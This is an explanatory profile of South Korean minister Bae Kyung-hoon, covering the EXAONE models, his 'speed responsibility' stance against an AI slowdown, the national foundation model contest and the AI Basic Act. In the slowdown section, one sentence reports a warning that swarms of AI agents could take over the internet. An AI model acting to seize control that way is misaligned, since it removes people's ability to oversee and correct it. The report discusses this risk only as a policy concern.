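# Bae Kyung-hoon: from LG AI Research chief to South Korea's science and ICT minister

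## Who is Bae Kyung-hoon, and how did he come to run South Korea's AI policy?

Bae Kyung-hoon (배경훈, born 1976) is a South Korean AI researcher who heads the Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology). The ministry handles research policy, telecommunications and most of the government's work on AI. Bae took office in July 2025 under President Lee Jae Myung. Since October 2025 he has also been one of the country's two deputy prime ministers; the other oversees the economy. Before entering government he led LG AI Research, the LG conglomerate's AI laboratory, where his teams built the EXAONE family of large AI models. Translated Korean news often spells his name Baek or Paik, so a headline about "Baek Kyunghun" usually refers to him.

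### From computer vision to LG

Bae earned all his technical degrees at Kwangwoon University in Seoul: a bachelor's in electronic engineering and physics, then a master's and a doctorate in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. According to his official CV, reproduced by Austria's science ministry (BMBWF, 2026), he was at Samsung Thales in 2006 and at SK Telecom's Future Technology Institute from 2011. He moved to LG's economic research institute in 2016, to an AI post at the group's telecoms carrier, LG Uplus, in 2018, and to LG Sciencepark in 2019.

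LG founded LG AI Research on 7 December 2020 to secure core AI technology for the whole group and work on its hard AI problems (LG, 2020). The lab had its own hiring and pay rules, and it recruited Honglak Lee, a University of Michigan professor and member of Google Brain, as chief AI scientist. *The Online Opening Ceremony of LG AI Research Part. 1* (Bae, 2020) records Bae giving the launch keynote as the lab's head. His interests were industrial from the start. His personal page, *Kyunghoon Bae, Ph.D*, lists factory inspection by camera, car battery prediction and drug discovery alongside language models.

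### The EXAONE models

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can use to build many different services. Its size is usually given as its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes those values so that others can run and adapt it, though the licence may still prohibit many uses. A frontier model is one that is among the most capable at the time.

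EXAONE 1.0 came out on 14 December 2021 with 300 billion parameters, which LG (2021) said was the most of any model in Korea. It worked in Korean and English and could turn text into images and images into text. The name stands for "Expert AI for everyone", but the first users were LG's own companies, which planned to improve their chatbots and mine some 20 million chemistry documents for new materials. LG planned to open the model to outside partners and the general public in later stages. LG (2022) put the cost at more than 120 billion won over three years.

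LG unveiled the second version, EXAONE 2.0, on 19 July 2023. The launch announcement, *초거대 멀티모달 AI ‘엑사원(EXAONE) 2.0’ 공개* (2023), described three platforms built on the model: one that answered experts' questions with evidence, one for discovering materials and drugs, and one for designers. LG forecast that the discovery platform, its own product, would cut research time from 40 months to five.

On 7 August 2024 LG released a version of EXAONE 3.0 with 7.8 billion parameters, the first EXAONE model that outsiders could download. LG's *국내 최초 오픈소스 AI ‘엑사원(EXAONE) 3.0’ 공개* called it Korea's first open-source AI, but "open-weight" is the better term because the licence allowed only non-commercial research. Maginative's *LG Releases EXAONE 3.0* said the licence "severely constrains" use. The same article reported that the model beat others of its size on three English tests of everyday use and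 ranked first on the Korean ones. LG gave its employees a chat assistant, ChatEXAONE, at the same time.

LG released EXAONE 3.5 in December 2024, in sizes from 2.4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and again made it open for research. It could process about 100 pages of text at once, according to LG, and use web searches or uploaded documents to reduce invented answers.

In March 2025, LG released EXAONE Deep, Korea's first reasoning model, which works through many intermediate steps before it answers. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), LG trained it on 1.6 million worked examples, then 20,000 comparisons of better and worse answers, then 10,000 items for reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and is rewarded for its successes. The two smaller versions beat models of similar size, and the 32-billion-parameter version was competitive with the leaders.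 The survey also notes that LG did not release the training data or give details on how to improve the model after the comparison stage.

EXAONE 4.0, the last release of Bae's time at LG, came out in July 2025, just as he left. It combined quick answers and slow reasoning in one model and came in two sizes, 32 billion parameters and 1.2 billion, the smaller one for use on devices. The paper *EXAONE 4.0* (Choi, Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which lists Bae among the contributors, reports that the larger model was trained on 14 trillion tokens (word fragments), about twice as many as its predecessor. The licence still covered only research and education, but companies could now reach the model through a paid interface. Jo (2025), in *LG aims for global AI elite with next-gen Exaone platform*, described the paid access as a break with LG's habit of keeping EXAONE for business clients.

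These were its scores in reasoning mode, in percent, next to two much larger Chinese models:

| Test | EXAONE 4.0 (32 billion) | Qwen 3 (235 billion) | DeepSeek R1-0528 (671 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 85.3 | 81.5 | 87.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 66.7 | 58.9 | 70.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.4 | 71.1 | 81.0 |
| BFCL-v3 (using software tools) | 63.9 | 70.8 | 64.7 |
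| KMMLU-Pro (Korean professional knowledge) | 67.7 | 68.1 | 71.7 |

That was a strong model for its size in mid-2025, and it beat a rival seven times as large at mathematics and programming. But its mathematics score depended on long reasoning, and fell from 85.3 to 44.2 when the model had a quarter of the reasoning allowance. Both Chinese models also did better on KMMLU-Pro, LG's own test of Korean professional knowledge, so this table does not support choosing a Korean model for its knowledge of Korea.

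LG also called EXAONE 4.0 competitive with "frontier-class" models, by which Choi and colleagues meant open-weight models with more than 100 billion parameters. That comparison excluded the closed American models. In September, Kim (2025), an AI policy research director at a Korean state agency, presented a chart that included them. EXAONE 4.0 scored 64, level with Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and nine points behind the leader, xAI's Grok 4. So the model was close to the frontier in the summer of 2025, but not at it. All of these models are old by late 2026 standards.

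### What the lab published on ethics and risk

*EXAONE 3.0 7.8B Instruction Tuned Language Model* (An, Bae and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest public account of risk from Bae's years at LG. It sets out LG's ethics principles, discusses how people might misuse the model, and reports the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Outsiders could then compare the next model with those published results.

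The main evaluation in the EXAONE 4.0 report has six categories of test, from world knowledge to languages, and none for harmful behaviour. Choi and colleagues describe legal reviews of training data for copyright and privacy problems. They warn that the model may produce biased, false or inappropriate text, and they forbid malicious use. Their list of limitations does not include loss of human control over a model. The lab's other visible work on ethics was about bias. A joint centre with Seoul National University, which Bae co-directed from April 2022, included a project to stop models from learning prejudices about race, sex or age.

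### What he said before taking office

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled American ones at a much lower reported cost. The science ministry called an emergency meeting the following month, where Bae said that people were underestimating Korea's AI industry. Asia Business Daily's *Science and ICT Minister Nominee Baek Kyunghun* (2025) recalled the remark when he was nominated, and reported the evidence he had by then given for it, which was that Stanford University's 2025 AI Index had listed EXAONE 3.5, a model from Bae's lab, as notable. It was the only Korean model in the index, so the listing supports the claim that one Korean lab was better than outsiders assumed, but not his broader claim about the industry. The lab's releases in March and July 2025 also supported the narrower claim.

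At a National Assembly hearing in early 2025, Bae also said that failing to build a Korean foundation model would amount to "forfeiting national strategic assets" (Ahn, 2025, *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership*). This is the argument for "sovereign AI", meaning models that a country builds itself with its own infrastructure, data and experts. The view was convenient for the head of a company that built such models, but he has held to it in office.

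### The appointment

Lee nominated Bae on 23 June 2025. The president's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, said the aim was to bring Korea into the world's top three in AI. He said Bae would work with Ha Jung-woo, the head of AI research at the internet company Naver, whom Lee had made his senior secretary for AI eight days earlier. Lee had promised more than 100 trillion won (about $72 billion) of public and private money for the industry. Ahn quoted Choi Byung-ho of Korea University, who said that only a few Koreans could handle a frontier model from start to finish, and that speed mattered too much in the job to give it to a generalist.

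The industry was delighted with Bae's appointment. Cho Joon-hee, president of the Korean AI and software industry association, said in Asia Business Daily's *Bae Kyung Hoon* that the country might finally get AI policies rooted in industry. Cho was not a neutral judge, since Bae chaired the association's AI policy committee that year. Ministry staff were more cautious. One official admitted some surprise, because the post had usually gone to academics or administrators, and there was concern that basic science and telecommunications would lose out to AI. In *New science minister faces urgent tasks in AI, research and talent retention*, the physicist Oh, a former president of Seoul National University, reported the same unease among scientists, because the minister and the president's AI secretary now both came from AI.

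Bae responded to each group. He told reporters on 24 June that he was a scientist and technologist before he was an AI expert, and pointed to AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as proof that AI and basic research need each other. On telecommunications, he cited his time at LG Uplus. Neither answer fully addresses the worry that other fields would suffer. AlphaFold supports the case for basic science that AI can use but has little bearing on other research, and his job at LG Uplus was to direct AI technology. Whether those fields suffered has to be judged from the budgets, since his CV could not settle it.

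At his confirmation hearing on 14 July, Bae promised sovereign AI by the following year and said he would reform the research and development system, according to Financial News' *Candidate for Minister Baek Kyung-hoon* (2025). The Assembly adopted the hearing report without significant opposition, and Bae became the first member of Lee's cabinet to be confirmed. He took office on 16 July. Financial News' *Bae Kyung-hoon, Minister of Science and ICT, Inaugurated* (2025) lists the three aims he set out at his inauguration the next day: a place among the top three AI nations, a better research and development system, and more talent in AI and science.

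LG AI Research replaced him with two co-presidents, Lim Woo-hyung and Honglak Lee, whom it had recruited at its founding. Jo reported that at their first public event, on 22 July, an LG vice-president said the company had everything it needed for good AI "except infrastructure", and that the government was now stepping in to build it. Bae, who would do much of that building as minister, had been running the company's lab a few weeks before. LG later entered a new model, K-EXAONE, in the ministry's contest for domestic foundation models.

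### What the minister controls

On 1 October 2025 the government raised the ministry to deputy prime minister level for the first time in 17 years, as Asia Business Daily's *Construction Begins on National AI Computing Center, Infrastructure Expansion Underway* reported. The higher rank matters because other ministries handle much of AI policy. At a meeting of science and technology ministers on 30 April 2026, for instance, Bae pressed for quick results from AI across the public sector, according to Asia Business Daily's *Paik Kyunghun*.

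His own share is large all the same. The Lee government's programme of September 2025 contains 123 national tasks, five of them on AI. In a survey of state support for AI, the Korea University professor 김 (2026), in *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향*, shows four of the five under the science ministry:

- computing infrastructure, including the supply of AI chips, along with networks and data
- support for domestic models, AI start-ups and the spread of AI through industry
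- next-generation research, talent and the AI chip industry
- an "AI basic society", a heading that takes in ethics, safety and digital security

The fifth, AI in government services, belongs to the interior ministry. Bae's ministry also applies the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on AI, and oversees the Korea AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI risks. Bae is therefore responsible for both promoting the AI industry and overseeing its safety.

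A separate body, the National AI Strategy Council, sets AI strategy for the whole government. The president chairs it, and its mandate is to coordinate AI policy and decide its direction (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). It started work on 8 September 2025 and held about a hundred meetings in three months to draft a national plan for 2026 to 2028. *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026), the resulting plan, bears the names of both the council and Bae's ministry. It covers twelve areas, including defence, culture and regional industry, where a science minister could not give orders alone. A second group, made up of chief AI officers at vice-minister level, brings the ministries together under the president's AI secretary.

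The council influences the ministries mostly by checking their work. It reviews every quarter whether they are carrying out the plan, looks for duplication in their proposed AI budgets, helps to assess their performance, and is preparing a common framework for the many AI bills that followed the Basic Act. A standing vice-chair runs it from day to day. In May 2026 the standing vice-chair, Lim Mun-yeong, resigned to stand in a by-election, and Bae, already a part-time vice-chair, took over his duties. 이 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리, 국가AI전략위도 이끈다…컨트롤타워 공백 차단*, reported that the council gave expertise and continuity as its reasons. At the first meeting Bae ran, on 14 May, the council reviewed the ministries' first-quarter results, including those of his own ministry. For about three months, he was in charge of checking the ministries' progress while having more to carry out than any other official.

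That ended in August, when Ha Jung-woo returned from an unsuccessful run for parliament to become standing vice-chair with the rank of minister. At his first press conference, on 31 August, he called for a review of whether the ministry's foundation model project still served its purpose.

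## Why does Bae say South Korea cannot afford to slow AI down?

Two weeks after Ha questioned the ministry's project, Bae's policy faced a broader challenge from the American companies he wants Korea to catch. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI firms to slow, but not halt, the development of their most powerful models so that safety research and methods of checking models could catch up. Days earlier a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, Berkowitz reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon backed the call for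 a slowdown.

Bae answered on 16 September with a social media post whose title translates as "What AI needs is not speed control but speed responsibility".

### The argument of the post

In his post, Bae acknowledged worries about the huge investment race between the leading companies, problems with how they obtain and use data, and hard-to-predict dangers from high-impact AI, meaning AI used where it can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. He also mentioned the dispute over distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. He wrote that Korea had to take all of this seriously but could not afford to slow down.

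Bae's main reason was that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI would spread from technology to industry, the economy and national security. Korea also still had to move beyond language models to models that can see and act in workplaces such as factories.

He then said that moderating the pace is "an entirely different matter" for a country that has to catch up and create new markets at the same time than for one that is already ahead. His reasoning seems to be that a leading country would still have the best models if it paused, while a country that is behind would have little to fall back on. Bae did not mention that an American slowdown would help Korea catch up if Korea did not slow down too.

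His alternative is "speed responsibility" (속도책임), which means developing AI fast and strengthening safeguards to match. He compared it to driving with a foot on the accelerator and brakes that work. 김 of ZDNet Korea reported that these safeguards concern deepfakes, cybersecurity, privacy and changes to jobs.

This overlooks Amodei's main point, that safety work has already fallen behind and needs time. Bae's answer is that safety work should speed up too. That would be a good answer if money and effort could reliably speed it up, but he offered no evidence that they can. He also didn't say at what point Korea would slow down. Of the five programmes he promised to continue, only the AI Basic Act is a general safeguard. Another, a security-focused model, may help defend public systems. The other three build AI or spread its use.

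### Dependence, and the Mythos 5 export control

At a press conference on 20 July, his first anniversary in office, Bae warned that governments would increasingly control frontier models "almost like nuclear weapons". He asked whether Koreans could keep using their AI services if these suddenly stopped, or if prices rose 20 or 100 times (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독자 AI 확보 못하면 글로벌 기업에 종속...피지컬AI 3년 내 성과*). He gave no basis for these multiples, which were part of a rhetorical question rather than a forecast.

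Korea depends on both leading AI powers. Bae said that much of the public uses American services, while industry uses Chinese open-weight models. He believed the United States had already turned from promoting open models towards closed ones, and that China could follow (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*).

The fear of a cut-off had a real basis by then, because in June 2026 the US government had put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Bae took up the subject on 19 June at the launch of an industry alliance for "physical AI" (AI that acts in the real world through robots and other machines). He said that a country without its own AI ends up depending on someone else (안, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "AI 3강 넘어 '피지컬 AI 1강' 성장해야*). Ha drew the same lesson in August. Nam reported his warning that such controls could return at any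 time, which suggests that the June restrictions had ended or eased by then.

The episode is Bae's best evidence because it shows that Washington is willing to restrict foreign access to a leading model, though not that a restriction would last. But a Korean model would still depend on American chips. Bae estimates that a Mythos-class model would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, the chips that train and run AI. Chips already in a Korean data centre are much harder to withdraw than an online service, so a Korean model would improve the country's security, but South Korea would still need Washington's consent to get the next generation of chips.

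Bae knows about this weakness. On 20 August, he said that a data centre full of Nvidia chips was not enough and promised more support for trials of Korean AI chips (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "GPU만 꽂는 데이터센터 안돼...국산 NPU 실증·글로벌 진출 지원*).

### The foundation model contest

His oldest remedy is the independent foundation model project (독파모, Dokpamo). The ministry lends computing power to Korean teams building their own foundation models and eliminates some teams at each stage. Former contestants include Naver and NC AI. Motif Technologies, a start-up, joined late through an extra call for entries, according to *독파모 2차도 이변 없었다···LG·SKT·업스테이지 생존* (정, 2026).

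Four teams took part in the second stage. On 18 August the ministry announced that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage would go on to the third, and that Motif was out. The score had three parts. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*, gives the averages, and Kim (2026), in *LG Corp. Ranks First in Expert Evaluations by Dokpamo*, the highest scorers:

| Part | Maximum | Average | Gap between first and fourth | Highest scorers |
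|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 | Motif on the Artificial Analysis index (11.9 of 25); SK Telecom on a Korean state agency's tests (13.4 of 15) |
| Expert judges | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 | LG AI Research (29.5) |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 | SK Telecom among AI experts (11.6 of 15); LG AI Research among the public (7.6 of 10) |

Motif led the competing teams on the Artificial Analysis index, an international comparison of AI models, but was eliminated. Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister who announced the result, said Motif's technology was world class but its model had scored somewhat lower for usability. Two days later the ministry said Motif had also done poorly on expertise. Some people had suspected teams of tuning their models to the tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which found no sign of systematic memorisation, and the ministry left the matter out of the scoring.

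Each surviving team gets about 1,000 GPUs for the second half of 2026, which would cost about 40 billion won to rent for six months. In July the figure had been between 500 and 735 GPUs. The third stage was meant to leave two winners, expected early in 2027 according to 박 (2026) in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*, but by the end of 2026 according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026).

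Bae has since questioned the eliminations. In a post on 30 September, he promised that the project would continue but said it should now focus on developing more contenders rather than deciding which to drop. He explained that the original elimination format was due to a shortage of GPUs. He also wanted the models to attract customers, not only score well on benchmarks.

### LG in a contest run by its former chief's ministry

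LG's entry, K-EXAONE, descends from the models Bae's teams built. In the second stage, LG ranked last of the four on the Artificial Analysis index but first with the expert judges. One unnamed expert told Kim that LG had made its model bigger without properly doing the later training on worked examples, and said they saw nothing innovative in that.

The ministry answered some of the questions. The judges were ten outsiders, three from industry, five from universities and two from research institutes. They read written submissions and questioned the teams, and the ministry dropped each team's highest and lowest marks before averaging the rest. It said no single benchmark should decide the result. For the public panel, officials checked each applicant's employer, took conflict-of-interest pledges and excluded some people on those grounds.

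The ministry did not publish each team's scores or the judges' reasons. LG's mark from the experts was less than one point above the average, but the contest was close, so without the total scores outsiders cannot work out whether LG would have survived with an average mark. Publishing the totals would be easy for the ministry, although Ryu argued that detailed scores could harm the companies.

These questions were all about the judging. Neither Kim's article nor the briefing that 안 reported addresses whether Bae holds LG shares or recused himself from decisions affecting his old lab. Ryu presented the August result, but that does not amount to a recusal by Bae, who has stayed involved in the project. He welcomed the teams at their first public presentation and has announced changes to the format. None of this shows that he favoured LG, but the defence against that suspicion depends on ten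 judges whose reasoning the public cannot see.

### A separate frontier project

Bae's argument depends on South Korea having a model that could replace Mythos if Washington cut off access, and the contest was too small to produce one. In September the ministry asked for 4.7 trillion won ($3.49 billion) in the 2027 budget for a domestic model on a par with the world's best. The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026) put the ministry's total AI request at 9.4 trillion won, so this project is half of it. The state would buy a stake instead of making a grant, according to 이데일리's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026).

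At a parliamentary audit on 6 October, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha asked who had decided to spend so much and demanded the minutes. Bae replied that the idea was his own, that the project was still at the ideas stage and that some minutes were not in order (서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의*).

Park returned to the subject on 23 October. By then the plan amounted to 16 trillion won, 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors, and Park said that a company with so much capital could become a monopoly privilege for a favoured group. Bae replied, according to 서 (2026), *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*, that the ministry had first meant to give the work to the contest's two winners. He expected accusations of favouritism because each winner would have gone from about 1,000 GPUs to more than 10,000, so the ministry chose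 an open call and an equity stake instead. He had not decided whether to set up a special-purpose company.

The open call matters more to LG than the August scores. Under the first plan, LG would have won the frontier contract by reaching the final two. That is no longer guaranteed, though LG can presumably still apply.

### AI for All

The third remedy is for ordinary users. The ministry has promised everyone free access to AI for All (모두의 AI), a set of assistants built on Korean models. On 28 August it chose three of the six bidders, groups of companies led by SK Telecom, Kakao and KT, and gave them 512 GPUs to share. State money for the running costs is to follow in 2027, according to 안 and 정 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수 [종합]*. The target is at least 10 million monthly users (박 (2026), in *SKT·카카오·KT, '모두의 AI' 개발 시동…1000만 MAU 목표*).

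All three services are due to start on 15 December. People will reach SK Telecom's by phone call and text message, Kakao's inside the KakaoTalk messenger, and KT's on television and online (김, 2026, *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시*). SK Telecom also planned to let users obtain 83 kinds of official certificate. LG AI Research and several other LG companies belong to Kakao's group, which named EXAONE as one of its models.

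The services may not stay free. According to a ZDNet Korea headline of 1 December, President Lee opposed providing them for free and had proposed a "data dividend".

On 4 September Bae told the companies that the project would fail if the services were not clearly different from foreign ones (안 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "외산 AI와 차별화 못하면 '모두의 AI' 실패" [현장]*). After trying the Korean services in November, he said they were better than he had expected and could compete with American services to some extent. If Koreans adopt them, being cut off from foreign AI would do less harm, and the domestic models would gain the users they now lack.

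### How close is Korea to the top three?

By one measure, Korea already ranks in the top three, the goal Bae set when he took office in July 2025. In his post of 30 September, he cited Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which counted eight notable Korean models for 2025, up from one in the previous edition. Only the United States and China had more. This fast progress supports his claim that Korea has several capable labs.

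But a count of models is weak evidence of how good the best one is. The leading Korean team earned 11.9 of a possible 25 points on the Artificial Analysis part of the August contest. In July, the ministry's target was to have a model at the level of the world's top ten by the end of the year, which suggests it did not have one yet (박 (2026), in *과기정통부, 글로벌 최상위 '독자 AI 모델' 승부수…550조 AIDC 투자 뒷받침*). Motif's results are more encouraging, though awkward for Bae because his ministry eliminated the team. A ministry official compared its results on hard coding and agent tests to those of the leading global companies (안 (2026), in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*).

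So Korea can claim third place in the number of notable models, well behind the top two countries, but not yet a frontier model, which it needs according to the argument about dependence.

### Does the argument hold?

Amodei called for moderation at the frontier, and Korea is not there, so the distinction between leaders and followers does exempt the contest models from his call. It is a much weaker reason to exempt the new project, because a Mythos-class model would be one of the systems Amodei was worried about, and building it later than others would not make it safer.

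Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the slowdown proposals depend on rivals acting together. The White House does not want to lose its lead over China, and each country that exempts itself gives the others another reason not to slow down. Korea adds little to that pressure today, which is the best defence of Bae's position, but it would add more if his plans succeeded.

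The Korean executives whom 김 of ZDNet Korea quoted after the post did not want a slowdown either. Kim Dong-hwan, head of the AI company 42Maru, wanted industrial support and safety rules together, with a public debate about the rules and a larger role for Korea in writing international ones. Park Ji-hwan, head of Think for BL, said research should continue but society should decide separately how far to use the results. Bae's formula of "speed responsibility" would accelerate both research and industrial use, and it has no stopping point. Park's approach would add one, letting Korea keep up with the technology while holding back its riskier uses.

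유 (2026), in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에*, complained that the ministry had announced how much it would spend without saying how it would choose companies or what they would gain from taking part. 유's August report on the contest had already described repeated changes to its rules and a growing view that picking a winner among Korean firms would not be enough to compete globally.

Bae replies partly by pointing to the two-track plan, under which the contest models serve industry and a much larger project aims for the frontier. He also cites Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, as proof that a newcomer can challenge the best models at relatively low cost. The planned budget is at least of the right order of magnitude. He put the hardware for a Mythos-class model at about 3.5 trillion won, which would leave 1.2 trillion of the state's money for everything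 else, before any private investment. But Mythos 5 already existed in June 2026 and the Korean money is for 2027, so the frontier will have advanced by the time the chips are running. Bae told the Assembly that American ambitions were several times greater than Korea's initial targets (Lee, 2026, *Korea has no plans to follow US push to replace term AI*).

Kimi K3 also supports the cheaper option of adapting the best open-weight model. Many Korean workplaces have already done this, and Bae said in September that the country should take that seriously. He objects that China may stop publishing its models. That could happen, but companies would keep the ones they had downloaded, so Korea would fall behind gradually and have some time to respond. Bae himself plans to build the public sector's security model by fine-tuning models Korea already has. For most everyday uses, then, the dependence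 argument does not justify building a model from scratch. It is much stronger for defence and critical systems, where a government may need to know how a model was trained and be able to keep improving it without a foreign supplier.

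## How is his ministry applying the AI Basic Act?

The AI Basic Act is the main restraint in Bae's formula of "speed responsibility", but he inherited it. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, when Yoo Sang-im was minister, as The Asia Business Daily's *Not the End but the Beginning* reported. The Act merged 19 bills, and both main parties overwhelmingly supported it, according to Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. It took effect on 22 January 2026, six months into Bae's term.

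Bae's ministry wrote the detailed rules under the Act, which consist of an enforcement decree, a set of guidelines and two notices that are still in draft. The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, one day before the law took effect (Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026)). The Act leaves so much to these rules that the ministry had a lot of room to decide how strict to be.

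### What companies have to do

The Act's duties apply to "AI business operators". These include developers, which make AI and provide it to others, and deployers, which use someone else's AI in their own product or service. AI used only for defence or national security is exempt. The ministry enforces the Act and can order a company to stop or correct what it is doing.

**Notice and labelling (Article 31).** A company must tell users in advance if its product runs on generative or high-impact AI. It must also label generated output, especially clearly if people could mistake the output for something real. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, explains that an on-screen notice can be enough inside a chatbot or game, while images and videos that users can download or share need clearer labels. Companies don't have to notify users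 where the use of AI is obvious or purely internal.

**Safety of the largest models (Article 32).** Developers must identify, assess and reduce the risks of a model if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations (the total number of calculations), it uses state-of-the-art technology and it could broadly affect basic rights. The EU's equivalent compute threshold is ten times lower. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a draft notice would also require developers to report to the ministry every year and within seven days of a serious incident.

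**High-impact AI (Articles 33 to 35).** The Act lists ten areas, including energy, health care, transport, school assessment, and hiring and loan decisions (CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025)). A system in one of these areas counts as high-impact only if it could also seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. Companies must check this before launch and can ask the ministry for a ruling, which takes 30 days, or 60 with an extension. If the answer is yes, they have five duties, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025):

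- run a risk management plan
- prepare to explain the main criteria behind results and give an overview of the training data
- protect users
- name a person who supervises the system
- keep records for five years

They must also publish the main points on their website, except for trade secrets. A company that has already met similar duties under another law, such as the one on digital medical products, does not have to repeat them.

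Article 36 requires a foreign company without a Korean office to appoint a representative in Korea if it meets any of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, revenue from AI services of 10 billion won, or an average of one million Korean users a day. A smaller company may also need one if the ministry has fined it for ignoring an order.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. As enacted, the Act allows fines only for failing to give advance notice, failing to appoint a representative, or disobeying an order from the ministry. A company that neglects its risk management plan can therefore be fined only if the ministry orders it to act and it refuses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* notes that the EU's penalties are higher and that the Korean law, unlike the EU's, does not ban any uses of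 AI outright.

### Example: screening job applicants with a foreign model

Suppose a Korean software company builds a hiring tool on an American language model and sells it to an employer, which uses it to score applicants. The Act would probably apply like this:

| Party | Role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| American developer | Developer | Notice and labelling; safety duties if the model meets the Article 32 tests; a Korean representative if it has no office there and passes a size test |
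| Korean software company | Deployer | Check before launch whether the tool is high-impact; tell users that it runs on AI; carry out the five high-impact duties |
| Employer | Probably a user | Probably none under this Act |
| Applicant | Neither operator nor user | None, and no clear right to notice |

The software company has the hardest job because it must be ready to explain how the tool reaches its results, while the American developer only has to make an effort to supply the information the company needs. The draft decree would treat a deployer's duties as met if the developer had already met them, but that is little help here because the maker of a general language model is unlikely to have written a risk plan for Korean hiring.

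The applicant's position is worse. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), by a law professor at Seoul National University, argues that the ministry changed whom the Act protects without amending it. The Act was originally meant to protect "affected persons" from developers and deployers. Under the ministry's rules, Park writes, it mainly protects "users", including businesses, from the companies that supply them. In this example, the protected user is the employer.

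The gap could be wider if the employer built the tool itself. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Korean firm Bae, Kim & Lee, described a similar case at a seminar on 16 November. A bank that screens loans with its own AI could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so is not an AI business operator. If so, it would have no duty to tell applicants that AI had assessed them, and people who don't know that can hardly challenge the result. Kang claimed only that the Act's wording leaves room for this argument, not that the bank would be right.

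Having a person make the final decision does not settle the question either. If a recruiter sees the tool's score before choosing, someone has to work out how much the score influenced the choice. Kang wants clearer criteria for judging that influence.

### Example: is K-EXAONE above the threshold?

A common estimate of training compute multiplies six by the number of active parameters and by the number of training tokens. Active parameters are those a model uses for any one token. K-EXAONE has 236 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. If LG trained it on 14 trillion tokens, as it did EXAONE 4.0, the sum is:

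6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (14 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a fiftieth of the threshold. K-EXAONE would need about 725 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶, so the exact token count does not affect the conclusion. Its successor has 750 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, according to LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE 2.0*. Training it on as many tokens as K-EXAONE would take 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. The formula leaves out some of the later training, but that would have to use far more computation than the training it counts to close the gap. Both estimates are also below the EU's threshold.

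So the Act's duty on large models does not apply to LG's entry in the ministry's contest, but would probably apply to the frontier model that Bae wants to build next. If each of the 10,000 or so chips in his estimate performed 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second during training, they would pass the threshold in about two months. The ministry would then be enforcing safety rules against a company in which the state owned a stake.

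### The pause on fines

The ministry decided early to regulate companies lightly. In September 2025, less than two months after Bae took office, The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported that the rules would follow a principle of "minimum necessary regulation" and that a guidance period would come before any fines. In November the ministry set that period at one year or more to give companies time to prepare and help the law start more smoothly.

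Bae put industry first when he commented on the draft decree. He called it the "institutional cornerstone" for making Korea one of the top three AI powers, and promised to consult widely so that the final text would support both growth and trust.

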